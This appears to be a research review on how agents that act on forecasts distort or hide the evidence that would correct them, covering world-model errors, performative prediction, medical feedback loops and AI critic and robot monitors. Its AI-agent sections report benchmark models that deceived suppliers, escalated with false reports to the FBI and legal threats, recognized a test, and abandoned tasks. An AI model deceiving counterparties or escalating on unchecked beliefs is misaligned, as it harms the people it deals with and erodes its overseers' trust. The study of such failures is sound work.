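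The two training sets also show how an accuracy test can miss this problem. One contained only human demonstrations, while the other added simulated results of altered actions. Models trained on either set predicted the results of the demonstrators' own actions about equally well. On random actions, the model trained only on demonstrations had more than three times the other model's error in predicting the block, and its planner covered only 43.8% of the target. A planner must evaluate many actions that no demonstrator would choose, so a test on recorded behaviour leaves out the predictions the planner most depends on.

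### How badly can a model misrank plans?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it is almost unavoidable for a world model to misrank some policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can freely adjust how often it takes each action. There, any model that distinguishes between policies at all must either rank every pair correctly or put some pair in the wrong order. This remains true if the agent considers only policies that are nearly the best.

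The theorem doesn't say that the mistake is large or that a planner will make it. For that, the same work gives a bound. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Let *H* be the effective horizon, which is 10 if each later step counts 10% less than the one before. Rearranging the published formula gives

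*g* = *H*(*H* − 1)δ / (1 + (*H* − 1)δ).

If the model then scores one policy more than *g* above another, the other policy cannot truly be better by more than *g*. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, *g* is 0.83, where the maximum total reward is 10. With a horizon of 100, *g* is about 50, where the maximum is 100. While *H*δ is small, the bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon, much as in imitation learning. Like the compounding bound, it describes the worst case, and most models will do better.

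### Which errors change the decision?

Average prediction error is a poor guide to how well an agent plans because it counts mistakes that don't affect which action it chooses. In a puzzling result from Zhang and colleagues, SALT and the standard model had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon on a task with a cube, but SALT succeeded in 94% of trials and the standard model in 67%.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part shared by all candidate plans and a part that differs between them. The average squared error equals the sum of the two squared parts. Suppose a model predicts that every plan will leave a block 3 cm further right than it really will. This shared error is harmless if the goal is to move the block as far right as possible, because the best plan still has the furthest predicted position. But it can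 matter if the goal is a particular spot. If one plan would really leave the block 2 cm left of the spot and another 1 cm right of it, the model predicts 1 cm and 4 cm to the right, and the planner chooses the first plan, which is worse.

Min and colleagues tested four models on four tasks, with 256 starting points per task and 300 candidate plans from each. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the error shared by all plans was larger than the error in the differences between plans. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of a fifth model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which to fix first. Min and colleagues also tried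 new training objectives in 72 runs. Some improved the predicted differences between plans, but they could not confirm that the models then completed more tasks.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled which parts of the state contained prediction errors. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Twelve numbers described the state, but only six, such as the agent's position, affected which action was best. The others included a colour and the position of a wandering object. They added noise to one group or the other and compared two models whose total errors differed by only 1%. The agent succeeded in 97% of trials when most of the noise was in the irrelevant numbers, but in only 37% when most of it was in the relevant ones. Noise in the irrelevant numbers did no harm at any planning depth, while noise in the relevant ones did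 more harm the further ahead the agent planned.

Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers. But 48 of those models were accurate simulators with added noise, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven that learned from data. The learned model with the smallest error in the relevant numbers succeeded in only 4% of trials. It had learned to predict only those six numbers, and its rollouts drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

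Another model was trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but for the step where the agent picked up the key, it predicted a value of only 0.19 for the "carrying the key" variable. The door opened in the rollout only if that variable was above 0.5, so every plan that led through the door appeared to fail. The agent wandered on the wrong side of the wall and never reached the goal.

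## How does acting on a forecast change or hide the evidence about it?

The agent on the grid never went through the door, so it never made the observation that would have corrected its model. Similarly, when an agent acts to prevent a predicted harm and the harm doesn't occur, the agent can't tell whether its action prevented the harm or the forecast was a false alarm.

### The missing comparison

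*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will have a drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give the high-risk patients fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the records show a high-risk patient whose pressure never dropped, so the model appears to overestimate risk. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

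The table compares two imaginary hospitals. Each has 100 alarms, and the doctors treat every patient who triggers one.

| | Good alarm, effective treatment | Poor alarm, useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Drops that would occur without treatment | 80 | 10 |
| Drops that treatment prevents | 70 | 0 |
| Drops that doctors observe | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 90 |

The doctors see only the third row, which is the same for both hospitals. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are true and *e* the share of true alarms in which treatment prevents the harm. The doctors observe harm after a share *q*(1 − *e*) of alarms. If that share is 10%, *q* could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, which means that 0% to 90% of the alarms could be false. More records from the same policy would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

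One remedy is to occasionally withhold the action at random. If each hospital left ten of its hundred patients untreated, about eight of the ten would have a drop in the first hospital and about one in the second. The test would cause about seven extra drops in the first hospital and none in the second, so it does the most harm where the alarm and the treatment work best. Withholding the action may be acceptable for a heating system but usually isn't for a dangerous illness.

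Another is to act partially. If half a dose prevents half as many drops as a full dose, then *q* is twice the share of drops seen at half dose minus the share seen at full dose. In the first hospital this gives 2 × 45% − 10% = 80%, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on the assumption about doses. If half a dose prevented 60 of the 80 drops, the formula would give 30%.

The safest remedy, when it is available, is to measure something the action can't affect, such as the outdoor temperature in the heated-floor example. In Joo and colleagues' typhoon game, the companies' orders had no effect on whether the port closed, so the researchers could count the false alarms exactly. The doctors have no such measurement, because their treatment affects the blood pressure that the model predicts.

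Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole hospitals, units or teams to work with or without a predictive model. Such trials show whether using the model helps patients, which matters more than how many alarms are false. But they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Researchers can instead use existing records to estimate how each patient would do under each treatment, but only by assuming that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

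### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Acting on a forecast can also change the data from which an agent makes its next forecast. Suppose an app predicts how many cars a minute will cross a bridge at rush hour, and drivers who see a high number take another route. Let the traffic follow the rule

outcome = 100 − *b* · forecast,

where *b* measures how strongly drivers react. Each day's forecast simply repeats the previous day's outcome. The table shows the outcomes after a first forecast of 50.

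| Day | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 34.1 |
| 6 | 66.4 | 59.0 |
| 7 | 66.8 | 29.2 |
| 8 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The traffic settles at 66.7 when *b* is 0.5, but when *b* is 1.2 it swings more widely each day until it reaches a physical limit, such as an empty bridge. In both cases, a forecast of 100/(1 + *b*) would be accurate. When *b* is 1.2, that forecast is 45.5. Using the last outcome as the next forecast multiplies the distance from the accurate value by −*b* each day. With *b* still at 1.2, an app that moved its forecast only halfway towards the last outcome would multiply the distance by −0.1 instead, and would be almost exactly right by the third day. As with the water tank, a smaller correction can stabilize a loop that a full correction makes unstable.

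The bridge forecast is self-defeating because a higher forecast lowers the outcome. When a forecast is self-fulfilling, a higher forecast raises the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 10% of applicants would default if the bank forecast no risk, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the bank starts with a forecast of 10% and updates it to the latest default rate after each round of loans, the default rate will be 15%, then 17.5%, and will approach 20%. At 20% the forecast is accurate, but it causes half of the defaults.

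Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model back. Their main theorem says when repeated retraining will reach such a model. Let ε be the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let γ be the least curvature of the penalty for errors, and β a limit on how fast the slope of that penalty can change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

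ε < γ/β.

Otherwise retraining can fail to converge. For squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition for the bridge is *b* < 1. If all drivers avoided the bridge whenever the forecast was 50 or more, and all used it otherwise, no forecast would be right and retraining would alternate between an empty bridge and a full one.

An unstable model can be more accurate than a stable one, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. For example, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because heads then comes up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% makes heads come up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the coin has become more predictable. A forecaster rewarded only for low error can therefore gain by exaggerating.

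Researchers have since extended the convergence result. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers cases where several models retrain at once and cases where a model learns partly from data its predecessors generated. In one such case, retraining converges if the amount of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) discusses a related worry called model collapse, in which language models repeatedly trained on generated text may lose some of the variety in the original text.

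It is less clear how common such effects are. A forecast that nobody sees or uses can't affect anyone, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that these effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

The bank's forecast shows that a prediction can be accurate and still harmful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) works out when this happens in medicine. In its main example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best predictions. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops giving radiotherapy to the patients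 it would have helped.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the slow group would still survive, but only 20 of the fast group would. So 20 fewer patients survive for six months under the new policy.

Hospitals often judge such a model by its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks better because the patients it rated as poor prospects now die more often.

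Checking calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, would reveal a change here, because the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. But a helpful model also loses its calibration, as the sepsis example shows. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes no treatments or changes them only where treatment doesn't affect the outcome. Such a model is useless for choosing treatments, though it might still help a family prepare.

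A hospital can't interpret a change in a model's AUC without knowing how it treated patients before. The cancer centre used to treat everyone, and the slow group's treatment hasn't changed, so the higher AUC must come from worse survival in the fast group. If the centre had treated nobody before, the same rise would have meant better survival in the slow group. In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, withdrawing a beneficial model because its AUC fell. These inferences assume two kinds of patient, a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. A real hospital would rarely meet all three conditions, so it would do better to measure survival in a randomized trial than to infer it from the AUC.

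Retraining can make a harmful prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0%. Suppose that better equipment would by now save 30% of these patients. A forecast of 30% would be accurate if the hospital used it, but so is the forecast of 0%, and retraining will never move from one to the other. (The cutoff breaks Perdomo and colleagues' condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in survival.)

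A prediction can hide evidence even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change what happens from "operative" ones that change only how it happens. If doctors withdraw treatment because they predict a patient will die, and the patient would have died anyway, the prediction did no harm, but the doctors still can't learn from the death whether treatment would have worked.

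*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. This could break the loop in the ECMO example if some doctors ignore the cutoff. But doctors probably make exceptions for patients who seem stronger than their scores suggest, so these patients' survival would overstate how well other patients would do if treated.

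### When success removes the signal

An agent can also lose information by acting on other people's forecasts. A central bank that wants 2% inflation might raise interest rates whenever private forecasters, who may know things the bank doesn't, predict more than 2%. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that a strict version of this policy is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's expectations correctly account for the policy itself.

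As a simplified example, suppose forecasters notice a rise in oil prices that would push inflation from 2% to 3% if the bank did nothing. The bank lowers inflation by *k* points for every point by which their forecast exceeds 2%. The forecasters allow for this, so their forecast exceeds 2% by only 1/(1 + *k*) points, which is half a point when *k* = 1 and a tenth when *k* = 9. With *k* = 9, a survey error of a tenth of a point would be as large as the signal, and the bank's response to that error alone would move inflation by 0.9 points.

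If a central bank that relies on inflation forecasts could hold inflation at exactly 2%, the forecasts would always be 2% and would contain no information about oil prices. But then the bank wouldn't know when to offset a rise in oil prices, and a forecast of 2% would be wrong.

Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may be useful but that a central bank needs its own explicit model of how the economy works. In the example, the bank could watch oil prices directly and calculate a response. A constant private forecast of 2% would then be a sign that the policy was working, and would not leave the bank short of information. But the bank would be relying on its own model being right.

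### Reciprocal fear

When two agents forecast each other's actions, a signal can grow instead of fading. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both want peace could end up at war because each fears what the other fears. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

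The later version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) has the surprising result that fear of attack either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. *P* is the chance that the other side will attack for no good reason, perhaps through irrationality or an accident. Holding back is then worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*), so holding back is better if *P* is below one half. If both sides know that *P* is below one half for each of them, neither has anything to fear beyond the original risk. If *P* is above one half for either side, the other attacks in self-defence, and both end up attacking.

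Gradual escalation requires a different mechanism, which Schelling finds in imperfect warning systems. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely may require less evidence before it retaliates. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to attack after a false alarm. This puts the other side in greater danger, so it lowers its own standard of evidence.

If each side's chance of attacking is 2% plus half of the other's chance, both settle at 4%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 20%, and if each adds all of it or more, both chances rise to certainty. Schelling's general condition for stability is that the product of the two sides' reactions, which are the fractions in this example, is less than one. Each side could also mistake the other's reaction for independent confirmation of its fears, even though its own preparations caused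 that reaction.

A rise in danger doesn't always have this effect. A side with a more sensitive warning system is also harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would do the attacker more harm. That gives the other side a reason to require more evidence before attacking, and if that reason is strong enough, the two sides' reactions can dampen each other.

Both sides would often gain from agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive, but neither can easily check how much evidence the other will require in a crisis. Schelling therefore suggests changes that the other side can see, such as reducing one's own ability to launch a surprise attack. A richer side may even gain by buying its opponent a better warning system, since it would suffer from the opponent's false alarms.

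### Failure without a broken part

*Anticipatory system and Systems failures* (Tanaka, 1992) summarizes Robert Rosen's 1978 argument that a system relying on feedforward with a fixed internal model can fail as a whole when its environment changes, even if no particular subsystem fails. In all these cases, an agent might therefore miss the problem if it only checks whether its parts are working.

A house's heating controller has an outdoor sensor but no thermostat. In its model, the house loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, so at 0 °C outside the controller supplies 4,000 watts to keep the rooms at 20 °C. The owner then insulates the walls, and the loss falls to 120 watts per degree. The same 4,000 watts now heat the rooms to 33 °C. A technician who tested the sensor, the computer and the boiler separately would find each working as designed, because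 the fault is a mismatch between the model and the house.

This failure occurs in a feedforward system only if the environment changes in a way that matters and nothing corrects the model or the result. Here, a thermostat would limit the damage, and a controller that compared its predictions with the indoor temperature could update its model.

Tanaka describes a second way a controller can fail while following its rules correctly. If its model treats two different situations as the same, it may choose an action that passes the controller's own test but turns out badly by the standards of the people affected. Tanaka argues that a controller can't establish from inside that its model is free of such errors, because that depends on real states it can't observe directly. It can improve the model by learning from past failures, but an agent that acts on every alarm may have few clear failures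 to learn from.

Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* also applies the theory to ageing. It proposes that an organism could decline because its built-in models no longer fit its circumstances, even though its parts still work as they always have. This is much more speculative than the general argument. Old tissues do contain damaged cells and molecules, so a biologist would have to show that the mismatch preceded the damage or caused decline that the damage can't explain. The example of the overheating insulated house doesn't depend on this explanation of ageing.

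## What has happened when AI agents acted on predictions?

The heating controller in the insulated house had no thermostat, so it could not check its model against the actual temperature. Some AI agents could have checked a reading but acted on the prediction anyway. In other cases, one AI model has predicted that another was about to fail and interrupted it, sometimes ruining work that would have succeeded. Both failures can happen without a learned world model whose errors compound.

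### Mistaking an expected delivery for a delivery

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2 to operate the machine. The model found wholesalers with a search engine, ordered by email and received the goods a few days later. A second program, the sub-agent, did the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the model couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

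When a model placed an order, it received a confirmation with an expected arrival date, then a second email once the goods were in storage. Several models did not wait for the second email. On the morning of the expected date, they told the sub-agent to restock the machine. The goods sometimes came later in the day, in which case the sub-agent found nothing in storage and reported an error that waiting a few hours would have prevented.

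In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had broken down. It also misremembered the rules, believing that a run ended after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails about an imminent business failure and then declared the business closed. When a $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When asked to continue, it replied that the business was dead.

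The first mistake alone would have wasted only one morning. The run failed because the model kept its belief about the delivery even after the sub-agent's error contradicted it. In the terms Sennesh and colleagues use for the body, the empty storage was a prediction error, which should have led the model to correct its belief. Instead, the model treated it as a control error and took increasingly forceful action to remove it.

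Other models made the same mistake but failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the problem, then wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, writing that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the reverse mistake. It checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. The goods later arrived, but Haiku never checked again. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from thirty days to one second.

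An agent made a similar mistake outside simulation, when Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, put AI agents in charge of seven real vending machines. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent, acting as chief executive, whose customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs staff could issue. After about half an hour without a reply, the agent had mistaken the delay for a refusal, as Haiku had, and was describing the blockage as permanent and catastrophic.

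Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after writing hundreds of messages stating that its business had failed. It found that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, so it tried restocking again and made some sales.

A full memory doesn't seem to explain these breakdowns. The models could see only the most recent part of their history, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. The models weren't simply bad at the job, either. Sonnet's average final worth was $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, though its worst run ended at $476.

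### Do newer models still make this mistake?

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor benchmark, gives a model more chances to be wrong about a delivery. It adds late and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

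The best model, GPT-6 Astra, does not seem to make the delivery mistake badly enough to ruin a run. A model that never stocked its machine would finish with no more than its original $500. If even one of Astra's five runs had ended that way, the standard error of its average would have been at least $3,700, but the leaderboard lists a margin of only $1,074. Astra may still have sometimes restocked too early and then recovered, which its bank balance would not show.

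Andon Labs highlighted a different kind of failure in three other new models. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Both models had to know what had arrived to do this, so they could evidently keep track of deliveries at least some of the time.

Expectations can also distort how a model interprets events that have actually happened. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, describes a year in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled details of the original paper. It interpreted a supplier's collapse as a set-up and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th. Its suspicions were partly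 right, because the benchmark does include suppliers that cheat or go out of business. It is less clear whether those suspicions caused the small orders.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 also simulate a year in business. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as online merchants in 48 runs. The best combination of model and software averaged 27.3% of the final assets of three human participants who had never run an online shop. Each sale triggers a purchase from the supplier, so the merchants hold no stock and can't mistake an expected delivery for one that has arrived.

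Two AI agents running simulated shops acted on beliefs they hadn't checked. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods in which it could act. Qwen was bound to find out it was wrong when the simulation continued past day 285, but Kimi's inactivity removed most of the evidence that could have shown its belief was wrong.

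In a third benchmark, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models do buy stock in advance, and sales revenue takes at least nine days to become available. Ten of 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before they had received any revenue. The model may have been counting on income that hadn't arrived, but buying too much stock would have had the same result. In other cases, models left money unused that had already arrived. Across all runs, the bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the model had left enough money to cover the overdraft in a separate wallet.

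### When a monitor predicts failure

A company that runs AI agents may add a critic, a second model that watches each step and intervenes if it predicts that the agent will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether an accurate critic improves results. They ran the same tasks with and without the critic, a comparison that the doctors in the sepsis example lacked.

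Researchers trained a small language model, the critic, to score the risk that an agent's run would fail. Its training data were 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that it gave a random step from a failing run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run about 94% of the time.

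When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the critic either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or left the action in place and prompted the agent to reconsider (a warning). The researchers tested both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with adjusted ones, which made four versions. An agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

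The tasks came from three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA has varied tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated home. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
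| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful version. The best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its exact size, because the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. Some of the losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are far too large to be noise.

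### When rescues outnumber disruptions

Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. Rescues add *p*·*r* to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − *p*)·*d*, so

change in success = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

This is positive when *p*·*r* + *p*·*d* is greater than *d*, which means that

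*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

Before the full ALFWorld test, Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen on 50 tasks. Intervention rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes, so it would help only if the agent's failure rate without the critic was above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. That rate was 89%, so the predicted gain in success rate was 4.7 points. In 150 runs, that would mean about 16 rescues and 9 disruptions.

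The full test of 202 tasks showed a smaller gain. The pilot's margin was thin. If the true rescue rate had been 7% instead of 12%, the threshold would have been 89% and the predicted gain would have disappeared. The disruption rate is also hard to estimate when only one run in ten succeeds, because there are few successes to disrupt.

Vasudev and colleagues sometimes give the condition for a gain as *d*/*r* below 1, but in their own pilot *d*/*r* was 4.7. The two rates apply to groups of different sizes, so a gain requires more rescues than disruptions, not a higher rescue rate. On one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the critic. Intervention disrupted 11 of those and rescued 7 of the 42 failures, so *d* was 19% and *r* was 17%. The rates were almost equal, but the critic did harm because the agent failed only 42% of the time, below the 53% needed for a gain.

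Some of the other published counts are inconsistent. For MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, the paper lists 61 rescues and 62 disruptions, which would have left the success rate almost unchanged, but elsewhere it gives a ratio of 7.3 disruptions to each rescue. The measured success rates are more reliable evidence of how much harm the critic did.

The rates also need careful interpretation because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next without any intervention. Suppose an agent had an 11% chance of success on every attempt at every task. A second attempt without intervention would then "disrupt" 89% of its first-attempt successes and "rescue" 11% of its failures, and the overall success rate would stay the same. Vasudev and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each pair of runs from identical conditions, but chance can still affect how a run ends once an intervention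 has changed it. Including repeated runs without the critic in a pilot would better separate the critic's effect from chance.

### Why an accurate critic did harm

Every disruption occurred in a run that the agent would otherwise have completed correctly within two steps. When asked about a variety show that a radio programme might replace, Qwen immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but after three interventions and a long search it answered 2004. In another run, Qwen immediately identified the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic objected. Qwen then began a search, the critic objected again, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering.

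MiniMax was especially prone to this. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, so a larger step limit might have reduced its losses. More explanation didn't help, and MiniMax's success rate fell to 24.7% when the researchers replaced the fixed warning with one the model wrote for itself about the task.

The critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 HotPotQA questions. Since 58 of the 100 runs would have succeeded without intervention, at least 36 of those 58 had three or more interventions. The critic intervened this often despite its high AUROC, which measures how well a critic ranks steps, not how many alarms it raises at a particular cutoff. Vasudev and colleagues also measured the AUROC on steps from only 21 tasks, in runs without interventions. An agent that has just had an answer rejected may behave in ways that the critic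 flags as signs of failure.

Changing the critic's cutoff for intervening didn't bring Qwen's success rate up to the 57% it reached without the critic. With adjusted probabilities and rollback, the rate stayed between 43% and 54% at six cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.9. At the standard cutoff it was 51%, compared with 49% when interventions were equally frequent but random, so the critic's accuracy improved the success rate only slightly.

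Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is how well an agent absorbs a correction, not how well the critic predicts. They estimated that rolling back only the runs that would otherwise fail would raise HotPotQA scores by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These gains are small even with perfect prediction, which supports their conclusion about the possible benefit, but the estimates support it less well for the harm. Perfect prediction would turn MiniMax's loss of 26 points into a gain of 4, so false alarms account for the entire loss.

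These results may not hold for stronger systems. The main critic had only 0.6 billion parameters, and versions with 14 billion predicted no better, probably because the training data covered so few tasks. The interventions were also crude, since the critic could flag a problem but not identify it. A more capable agent might keep a correct answer despite a vague warning. The threshold formula would still apply, but *r* and *d* could be quite different, so a company would have to measure them for its own agent and tasks.

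### Robot monitors and the price of a false alarm

Robots pose a further problem because an interruption changes the physical situation. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied two AI models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation at many points in each run. They could then return to any saved point, have the robot either continue or first carry out a recovery routine, such as releasing its grip and pulling back, and compare the results.

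Even when an alarm correctly predicted failure, the agent often had no reliable way to prevent it. In a set of difficult tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of those runs had a saved point from which continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Allowing the recovery routine as well raised this to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither option reached 50% from any saved point. For a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the routine made recovery less likely.

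The researchers also calculated when it is worthwhile to stop the robot and start again. They treated one reset as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. One monitor, which raised an alarm if the arm had stopped making progress, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures. It did so at step 133 of 220 on average, so each correct alarm saved an average of 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. There were about 0.16 failures for every success, so the correct alarms saved the equivalent of about 0.0125 resets per successful run.

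Each false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, counting the reset and a new attempt minus the steps saved by abandoning the old one. Dividing 0.0125 by 1.24 gives a break-even false-alarm rate of about 1% of successful runs, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. To break even, the monitor needed 93% of its alarms to be true, and only about 66% were. For the second robot model, π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

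Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would lower costs only if it raised false alarms in less than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. None of the monitors tested was shown to lower costs for the two models at full strength. Sending the robot into the recovery routine instead of resetting it made false alarms much less costly, but not enough for the monitors to lower overall costs. Monitors did better where failures were common, which fits the pattern in Vasudev and colleagues' results. For the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one type of monitor lowered costs in three of six tests, with the largest saving where 34% of runs failed.

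The monitors did much better on standard accuracy measures. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, they passed 61 of 75 checks on five measures of accuracy and timing, but no combination passed the cost calculation. The accuracy results were high partly because every failure in the study was a timeout at step 220. A score that only counted elapsed steps had an AUROC of 1.0, since only failing runs lasted that long. When the researchers limited the progress monitor to the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64, because much of its apparent skill had come from recognizing failures that were almost complete.

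All the failures were timeouts, which also limits what the results show about whether a monitor is worth using. The robots wasted time but never broke anything, so stopping early could save little. If each failure had also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm had come early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate for OpenVLA-OFT would have risen from 1% to about 11%. The same monitor, with the same false alarms, would then have been worth using.

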